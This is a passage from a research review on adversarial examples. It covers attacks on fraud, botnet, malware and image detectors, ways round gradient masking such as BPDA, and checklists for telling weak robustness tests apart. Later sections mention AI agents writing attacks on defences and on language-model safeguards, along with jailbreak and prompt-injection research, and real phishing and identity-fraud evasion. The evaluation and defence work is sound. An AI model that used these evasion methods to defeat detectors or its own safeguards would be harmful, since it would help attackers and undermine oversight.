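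*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, cites an estimate that card fraud caused $33.41 billion in losses worldwide in 2024. Yet *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) notes that only a handful of papers have studied adversarial attacks on card-fraud detection. It proposes an attack that uses reinforcement learning and needs less access to the model and to customers' past transactions than earlier attacks did. The paper reports that this attack was the most effective against these detectors in tests on real and synthetic data. A bank may block a card after a few refused payments, so a realistic test should also count the transactions the attacker makes while learning.

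*Foe for Fraud* (2025) used gradient-based methods and found that models for detecting card fraud were vulnerable to black-box attacks and to adversarial examples transferred from other models. Anyone repeating such an attack should check that a thief could make each altered transaction.

A norm also doesn't reflect which changes a bank's staff would notice. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) mentions an alternative measure for credit fraud that accounts for each feature's importance and for human checks.

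### Success rates under realistic constraints

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked how many examples from standard attacks satisfied the known constraints of the data. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), one constraint was that total bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of PGD's examples satisfied all the constraints, while every example from FENCE, a gradient attack that adjusts related features together, did.

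FENCE evaded a neural network on all botnet examples in one dataset, but on only 15% and 29% of those in two others. PGD might succeed more often on those two datasets, but only by producing records of traffic that could not occur.

For malware, PGD again produced no valid examples, and a genetic search without constraints produced them 2% of the time. Adding constraints to the search raised this rate to 100%, but did not guarantee that a working program with those features existed. AIMED, which alters actual programs and tests whether they still work, evaded a random-forest detector 23.75% of the time.

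Attacks can still succeed often under realistic constraints. Rosenberg and colleagues' working programs fooled an LSTM more often than Hu and Tan's unchecked sequences did, although the two experiments used different data and numbers of queries.

### Training on examples that could not exist

Realistic examples are expensive to make. PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example and AIMED took 45.3 seconds, over 22,000 times as long. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore tested whether training on cheap, unrealistic examples would protect a model against realistic attacks. The table gives robust accuracy, and the text rows use DistilBERT, a small transformer:

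| Data | Realistic attack | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
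| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

PGD generated the unrealistic examples for traffic and malware, and DeepWordBug generated those for text by misspelling words. Training on these examples protected the botnet detectors fully, the text classifiers partly and the malware detector hardly at all. Using 6,000 unrealistic malware examples instead of 1,500 made no difference.

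The botnet figures cover only malicious traffic, so a detector that raised an alarm for everything would also score 100%. Indiscriminate alarms are unlikely to fully explain the results, because a separate measure of how well the detectors rank malicious traffic above harmless traffic barely changed after PGD training. But on the Rbot data that measure was only 63.52%, where guessing gives 50%, so the detector was poor to begin with.

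Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the directions of the perturbations. PGD and FENCE changed the traffic features in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.97, and both relied most on the same feature, the bytes sent from one port. The cosine between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED made much larger changes. Direction can't explain everything, because the two text attacks had cosines of about 0.9, yet training on misspellings gave only partial protection.

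The malware test also differed in that the researchers made its examples on a separate neural network, because a random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow. The training may have failed partly because of this mismatch, and not only because the examples were unrealistic. An engineer who wants to use examples that take little compute to make should first train on a small set of them and test the result against a realistic attack.

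## How to tell whether a reported result is real

A robustness test can mislead if the attack is too weak to expose a vulnerable network, or if the rules are so loose that an impossible or meaningless change counts as a success. The first error is harder to catch because a network that withstands one attack may still fail against another within the same limits, and one such failure is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

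### How a gradient disappears

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a raw score, or logit, of 2 and the wrong class 0. Softmax then assigns the wrong class a probability of about 0.12. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the wrong class's score equals that probability, so the attacker has a clear direction to follow.

Multiplying every weight and bias in the last layer by 100 changes the scores to 200 and 0. The order of the scores stays the same for every input, so the network gives the same labels and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the wrong class is now e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores it as zero. Every input slope is then computed as zero, so a sign step changes nothing and PGD returns its starting point. A gap of about 104 between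 the scores is enough to cause this.

In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. This can happen when a large gap between the raw scores makes the gradient of the softmax output almost zero. An attack can avoid this by using the difference between the raw scores instead, as Carlini and Wagner did against defensive distillation. The derivatives of that difference with respect to the two scores are 1 and −1, however large the gap.

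An attack can still fail after its arithmetic is corrected. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a network whose highest score was usually near 0 and whose other scores were near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. The network assigned each image to the class whose fixed point was closest to the image's features. Tramèr and colleagues therefore pulled the features towards each wrong class's point in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

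### Two rounds of broken defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on making their gradients useless to an attacker. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen.

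Some of these defences included a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and the slope of a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

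Other defences changed the image at random, so each gradient described only one random version. Attackers got around this by averaging gradients over many versions, as they did for printed objects. PixelDefend instead used a generative network to "clean" the image in many steps. Unrolling these steps produces a very deep network whose gradient can vanish or explode, as in a long recurrent network, so attackers used BPDA to avoid the unrolling.

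These results all use an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The defence in the second row did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the same study. Its designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. Their own results suggested this problem, because examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy of the two defences that did not rely on faulty gradients, both of which were forms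 of adversarial training.

By 2020 most designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 recent defences they selected from three leading conferences, though they didn't reduce every defence's accuracy to 0%. For one that mixed each image with random others, accuracy under attack fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% its network scored without the defence. For one based on adversarially trained detectors, it fell from 55% to 37%. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

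The original tests shared several faults. Some designers attacked only part of the defence, or reused an attack that had broken an older one. Others chose a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Suppose three detectors, one for each class, give the correct class a score of 3 and the two wrong classes scores of 1 and 0. An attack that maximises the highest wrong score can raise all three scores by 5, to 8, 6 and 5. Its loss rises from 1 to 6, but the label stays the same. A loss that subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong score would stay at −2, showing that the attack had made no progress.

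Another common fault was stopping too soon. The designers of one defence, a group of networks trained to differ in their predictions, used ten steps of ε/10. That is only just enough to travel from the original image to the edge of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages, at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, ten small steps | 48% |
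| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from misclassified images | 5% |
| More runs of the second attack | 0% |

Only one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was for speech. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately, compared the result with the start of the full transcript, and rejected the recording if the two differed too much. When its designers tested it, their attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues optimised the perturbation for both transcripts together and succeeded every time. Their median L∞ perturbation was 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser.

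"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) broke 13 published defences using only known techniques. Its attacks were consistently simpler than those in the defences' original evaluations, but no single attack would have broken all 13. AutoAttack, the standard package behind RobustBench, had only partly succeeded against two defences that the paper's attacks broke completely. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence for an unusual defence than for an ordinary network with adversarial training.

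### Checks for a weak attack

Many of these failures left visible signs in the published results. The following checks come mostly from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, and a tester can run them in this order:

1. Increase the number of steps. The success rate should never fall, and many steps should beat one. If doubling the steps still raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. If more steps lower it, the search is getting stuck or the software is losing good results.
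2. Raise the budget until there is no limit. Success should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If it levels off earlier, the attack is faulty.
3. Compare the white-box attack with transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks. It should do at least as well overall, and very few images should resist it but fall to the others. A better black-box result is strong evidence of gradient masking.
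4. Try random noise within the budget, with at least 10,000 samples per image. If noise finds errors that the attack missed, the attack needs improvement.
5. Compare the adaptive attack with one that ignores the defence. If they do about equally well, the adaptive attack probably doesn't suit the defence.
6. Remove the defence, or fix its random choices, and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug.

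The second check would have exposed a defence that combined several networks through error-correcting codes. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, a perturbation large enough to turn every image plain grey. Accuracy should therefore have fallen to the level of guessing, but they took the partial drop as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed an unstable series of logarithms and exponentials, then used stronger attacks, and accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from 57% to below 5%. The white-box attack on the car intrusion detector CANdito failed the third check.

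A tester who runs several attacks should count an input as robust only if all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack fools the model on inputs 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools it on inputs 31 to 90. Accuracy is 40% under each attack alone, but 10% when both are counted.

An implementation flaw can weaken a well-designed attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point it tried. If the search found an adversarial example at step 30 but lost it by the final step, the library reported a failure. Returning the best point found during the search fixes this.

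They also automated six checks. The first four flag a zero or undefined gradient, a loss that jumps between nearby points, a search that finds a successful example but doesn't return it, and a loss that is still falling when the search ends. These problems have fairly standard remedies. The last two flag an example that fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself, and an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Fixing these usually requires redesigning the attack's loss.

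Another approach is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) rebuilds the end of a network as a two-class classifier that is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. It also compares the attack with random search to show whether the planted example was too easy to find.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a network is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that some ineffective defences would pass their whole list, while Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not meet every item.

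### Questions about a successful attack

A high attack success rate also needs checking, especially if the attack's designers set the rules. These questions cover the most common problems:

- Did every altered input obey the stated limits? An L2 perturbation of 2.0 doesn't refute a claim of robustness up to 1.5. For programs, traffic and payments, the altered object also has to work.
- What is the success rate a share of, and how many attempts did each input get? One randomised classifier in Tramèr and colleagues' study misread 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try. At 5%, submitting the same image 50 times gives a 92% chance of at least one error with no perturbation at all. Athalye and colleagues used a much stricter rule for random resizing, and still reached 100% when they required ten errors out of ten.
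- Did the inputs come from the training data? A result on training data, such as that of Papernot and colleagues' film-review attack, may not hold for new inputs. A universal perturbation likewise needs new images for its test, and so do any settings the attacker tuned.
- Would people still give the altered input its original label? One defence claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 altered pixels, yet changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. A "success" at 55 pixels may simply be a correct reading of a new digit.
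- What happens without the attack? The report should give the ordinary error rate and the effect of random changes of the same size, much as the make-up study did by testing random make-up.

Checking an attack's successes can greatly lower its reported success rate. For example, a paper might report that an attack changed the label of 800 out of 1,000 inputs, or 80%. If the network had already misclassified 200 of the 1,000, including 150 of those 800, the attack succeeded on 650 of the 800 inputs the network had classified correctly. If 200 of these successes break the data's constraints and people would relabel another 90, 360 remain, and the success rate is 45%. If random changes flip 40 of the 800 correctly classified inputs, the baseline for comparison is 5%.

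### Can AI agents write the attacks?

Adapting an attack takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the code of 75 image defences, with 1,000 images to attack for each. Fifty-one of the defences were research implementations, and the other 24 were published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent counted as breaking a defence if it pushed accuracy below half its original level.

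| Model | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

The paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on research code as 6 of 51, but one caption gives 9 of 51. The gap between the two sets is large with either figure.

Much of that gap came from software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. It then made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. One model replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which gives an attack no useful direction.

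An agent's failure was therefore poor evidence that a defence worked. A success is more useful because anyone can check the altered images, though some of the benchmark's implementations may be weaker than the original defences. Attacks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defence, which is cheap enough to add to an ordinary test. Much stronger models have since replaced both models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

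Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Their argument was about tools that apply a fixed set of attacks, and it is weaker for an agent that reads the defence's code and revises its own code. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. Those attacks targeted safeguards and hidden instructions in text, so they don't show how often such agents would break an image defence.

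### Is evaluation getting harder?

Rando and colleagues argue that results have become harder to evaluate as research has moved from classifiers to large language models. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, whereas deciding if a chatbot's reply is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. The attacker may also write almost anything, instead of changing an input within a fixed limit. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the replies, which may count a harmless answer as a successful attack. A defence that filters replies with a similar model may then score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes.

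Rando and colleagues add that the companies behind many leading models keep the weights private and change the systems without notice, so others can't repeat a test. Gradient attacks also work less well on text, and Rando and colleagues say that people still find the strongest attacks by hand. *Claudini* weakens that last point by beating other automated methods, but this doesn't show that it can beat human experts.

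Rando and colleagues also discuss three main objections to their view. The first is that the problems are harder because researchers have turned from toy perturbations to real threats. The second is that a chatbot has an easier task than an image classifier, since it only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. The third is that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

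For systems that handle both images and text, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly finds no defence that combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability. Convolutional and recurrent classifiers are easier to evaluate. Their owners have the weights, most test inputs have a known label, and the tester can state a budget in advance, so weak tests are usually avoidable.

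## What the surveys and incident records show

Many of the standard surveys of adversarial attacks date from 2018 to 2020. They explain the early attacks well but miss most of the later corrections. Records of real incidents include many cases of people fooling machine-learning systems, but hardly any of those people used the methods in the surveys.

### Two general surveys from 2018

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, by Naveed Akhtar and Ajmal Mian, reviews work that was mostly less than two years old when they wrote it. They compare twelve attacks by the attacker's knowledge and goal, the norm used to measure the perturbation, the number of steps, and whether one perturbation works on many images. They also rate each attack's strength in asterisks, based on their impression of the literature rather than a common test. They give recurrent networks one paragraph,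 on Papernot and colleagues' work with LSTMs.

Their main conclusion is that adversarial attacks are a real threat to deep learning in practice. They support it with a chapter on real-world attacks that use printed pictures, road signs and 3D-printed objects. Researchers carried out these attacks as experiments, which show that a perturbation can still fool a network when seen through a camera, but not that criminals use such perturbations.

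Several of the survey's other conclusions have lasted. Akhtar and Mian wrote that near-linear behaviour contributes to the vulnerability but doesn't fully explain it, and that defence designers should expect attackers to adapt. They also identified Madry and colleagues' adversarial training as the only defence that had been extensively evaluated, and its robustness held up in later tests. Their statement that adversarial examples often transfer well still holds for many image classifiers, but targeted examples failed to transfer even between identically trained copies of DeepSpeech.

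*Adversarial Examples*, by Xiaoyong Yuan and colleagues, sorts attacks along seven axes:

- whether the error is a false alarm or a miss
- what the attacker knows
- whether the attack is targeted
- whether each input needs its own perturbation
- whether the attack minimises the perturbation or only limits it
- whether it takes one step or many
- how it measures the perturbation

This is still a useful checklist for reading a paper, although it omits the number of queries and whether the altered object still works. Fourteen of the fifteen attacks in the main table cause misses. The exception generates images that look meaningless to people but that a network classifies with very high confidence. These images have no original label to preserve, so they don't meet the definition of an adversarial example used here.

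Only one of the fifteen attacks was tested on LSTMs. Two of the sixteen entries in a second table, on applications, involve recurrent networks. In one of these, researchers fooled all sixteen question-answering models they tried by adding a distracting sentence to a passage.

The two surveys also disagree on basic facts. Akhtar and Mian's table lists L-BFGS as a one-shot attack limited by the L∞ norm, although their own formula uses L2, and it lists FGSM as targeted. Yuan and colleagues list L-BFGS as iterative and measured in L2, and FGSM as untargeted, which matches the original methods. But the January 2018 version of their survey wrongly says that the loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack uses softmax outputs, when it uses the raw scores. This mistake is more harmful because a tester who followed the survey could bring back the gradient masking that the attack was designed to avoid.

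Both surveys also give the success rate of the one-pixel attack as 70.97%, a figure that was changed to 67.97% in the published paper. The surveys are still useful for finding papers, but a tester should take formulas and numbers from the original papers.

### Surveys of particular fields, and NIST's taxonomy

Chakraborty and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) is another general survey that also covers poisoning and attempts to extract information from a model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), by Han Xu and colleagues, is a better starting point for comparing kinds of data. Wei Emma Zhang and colleagues reviewed attacks on language models of the time in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019). Serban and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) discusses at length competing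 explanations of why adversarial examples exist. Rosenberg and colleagues, who also built the working malware described earlier, published a survey on security in 2020. All five surveys came out before chatbots were in wide use.

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy is the best general starting point among the recent works. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same classification of attacks to every kind of data, and list six common types:

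- images, including infrared, radar and LiDAR
- text
- audio
- video
- cybersecurity data, such as network traffic and programs
- tables

The surveys also report that researchers increasingly study models that combine several types of input. Some papers found that these models resist attacks better, but in others, researchers fooled them by altering all the inputs at once. Heart traces and other sensor readings have no separate entry, so anyone testing networks that use them will need the specialist papers.

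NIST considers adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences against evasion. Vassilev and colleagues also compare machine learning with cryptography, where some methods are proven secure under stated conditions. Widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so most defences are judged by tests and may fail against a new attack.

The 2026 reviews cited in earlier sections are narrower. Morshed and colleagues cover one-pixel attacks, and Gupta and Passerone cover vehicle vision.

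| Survey | Year | Domains | Treatment of recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian | 2018 | Computer vision | One paragraph |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2018 | Mainly images, with some text, malware and game-playing | One of 15 attacks and two of 16 applications |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2018 | General, including poisoning and privacy | Little |
| Han Xu and colleagues | 2019 | Images, graphs and text | Some, mainly through text |
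| Wei Emma Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Language | Extensive |
| Serban and colleagues | 2020 | Object recognition | Little |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 2020 | Security | Malware detectors that read sequences of calls |
| Vassilev and colleagues | 2025 | Six types of data, plus combinations | No separate category |

### How many papers there are

No survey can keep up with the number of papers. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote many of the attacks in earlier sections, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 entries according to a November 2019 update to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), and 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University continued the list and had added 2,806 entries by 1 September 2026, for a total of 16,503.

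Carlini's list grew by about 180 papers a month between 2019 and 2025, and Waseda's has grown by about 240 a month. Part of the difference may come from how Waseda selects papers. Waseda trained a simple classifier on the words in Carlini's entries, and lists every new paper that the classifier scores at 40% or more.

On papers held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, which means that a randomly chosen paper from Carlini's list would outscore a randomly chosen paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. But when most papers are irrelevant, even a good classifier can produce a list with many irrelevant papers. Suppose 20,000 papers appear in a month and 200 belong on the list. If the classifier finds all 200 and wrongly accepts only 0.5% of the rest, it adds 99 irrelevant papers, about a third of the result.

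The list for August 2026 has 226 papers. About 40 score 90% or more, and about a quarter score below 50%. The low-scoring papers include a study of Spectre, a security flaw in processors, and a game-theory paper about allocating defences. Some high-scoring papers aren't about adversarial examples either, including one about backdoors that scores 96%.

Judging by the titles, close to half of the August papers concern language models, models that combine language with images, or agents built on either. Many of these are about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection or poisoned documents. The rest cover targets such as object detectors, face recognition, chest X-rays, malware, network traffic, financial risk, drone tracking, speech, aircraft engines and software that reads printed text. Two titles mention convolution and none mentions recurrence,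 but few titles name any architecture, so these counts are weak evidence of which architectures researchers attacked.

NIST's count, by Vassilev and colleagues, is more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024, or roughly 265 a month, but it covers all of adversarial machine learning, including poisoning and privacy.

These figures measure how much researchers study a subject. There are many papers on images partly because the datasets are public and the attacks are easy to run. Card fraud detection has few papers but may be just as vulnerable as image recognition, and a subject with thousands of papers may have had no real attacks.

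### What attackers have done

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) provide the most detailed look at real attackers in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These searches could easily miss cases, since someone reporting a scam may not use either term.

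They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers and sends pages to human analysts when it is uncertain. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages. Of those it was uncertain about, 9,174 imitated the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the other pages they reviewed had made the detector uncertain for reasons other than deliberate evasion, such as a new logo or a changing background.

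The 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one at a time:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Scammers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably did not compute gradients, but can't be certain because it is hard to tell how an altered image was made. Later accounts drop this caution. NIST's taxonomy states that the attackers did not use optimisation, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, states that none of the pages used an existing adversarial attack.

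The result is also limited because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-designed gradient attack is meant to make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the analysts would never have seen such a page. The study therefore shows what partly successful attackers do, but provides less evidence about those who succeed completely.

Identity fraud is the other large case. ID.me checks people's faces for several US state agencies that pay unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed the camera pictures and videos of someone else. In 2022, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

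The 80,000 figure counts only the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded. Many of these attempts were not adversarial examples in the sense used here. If someone holds up another person's photograph, the network may recognise the face correctly. The system fails because it can't tell a photograph from a live person, and training the network to resist small perturbations wouldn't help.

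The same taxonomy makes a demonstration sound like an incident. Its introduction says that adversarial perturbations have caused "people wearing glasses to be misidentified in high-security settings", and cites Sharif and colleagues among its sources. Their paper describes the indoor test in which three of the researchers wore printed eyeglass frames.

### Demonstrations against commercial products

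MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It includes both real incidents and tests by researchers, so an entry in it doesn't prove that a criminal used the method. Vassilev and colleagues describe four examples of evasion from it:

- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported evading a deep-learning detector of the traffic that malware uses to receive orders.
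- It also reported evading a detector of the web addresses that botnets generate automatically.
- Researchers found one method that worked on many programs against Cylance's malware detector.
- Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by first training a substitute model.

According to the taxonomy, none of these led to known attacks by criminals. But they show that commercial detectors have the weaknesses found in the laboratory, and that the substitute method can work outside the laboratory.

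*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reports that attackers in the ATLAS cases typically begin by finding a way to query the model as often as they like and see its responses. Limiting queries or making the responses less informative is therefore a sensible first defence.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is more sceptical about such cases. It asks whether the attack would have achieved what a real attacker wants, whether ordinary security measures could have largely prevented it, and whether academics carried it out without malice. For evasion, it proposes remedies such as auditing the model's predictions and restricting what they are used for. These are often cheaper than adversarial training and protect against attacks that use no perturbation.

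### Why the records contain so few gradient attacks

One explanation is that attackers have easier options. The phishing pages and the wigs support this, and so does the way large companies build their defences. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, whose layers check in turn whether an action comes from a script, whether the account is genuine, whether its activity looks normal, and whether the content breaks the rules. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack sit mostly in the last layer. Spammers aren't told which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The query attacks described earlier would work poorly with such unreliable responses, and the first layer is also designed to stop rapid automated queries.

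Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the main expense in an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving recognisable marks, rather than computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other attacks already get past its detectors.

A 2021 competition shows that even skilled attackers may not need gradients. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to copy the detectors with substitute models, but this takes many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They finished on the last of the 42 days, while the third-place contestant, who worked alone, had finished by day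 12. Apruzzese and colleagues use this to argue that query counts are a poor measure of effort. The number of days is also a rough measure, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.

The other explanation is that gradient attacks happen but nobody records them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice, including in incidents the media never covered. It also concluded that they are less common than ordinary security incidents. Practitioners may misjudge the cause of a failure, so the survey is better evidence that unreported attacks exist than of their number or methods.

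Companies have reasons not to disclose a successful attack, and some may never notice one. A malware detector that classifies a malicious file as safe with high confidence raises no alarm. Anyone who finds the file later may record an ordinary infection and never check why the detector missed it.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The evidence for the first is stronger in phishing and identity fraud, where investigators can see what attackers did. The second is hardest to rule out where an attacker can download a copy of the model and needs to succeed only once. But a lack of records is weak evidence for large estimates of the threat. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, and none of the records described here supports a figure close to that.

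Researchers have also concentrated on different targets from those that attackers choose. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included experiments on a real system.

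A company with a detector could learn more from its own records by collecting malicious pages or files that the detector confidently passed and that users or analysts later reported, then testing whether small random changes restore the correct answer. As Carlini and Wagner found with speech, a little noise can undo some adversarial examples, but it wouldn't correct an error caused by a missing logo. Attackers can make perturbations that survive noise, so a negative result wouldn't rule out a gradient attack, but a cluster of errors that noise corrects would be worth investigating.
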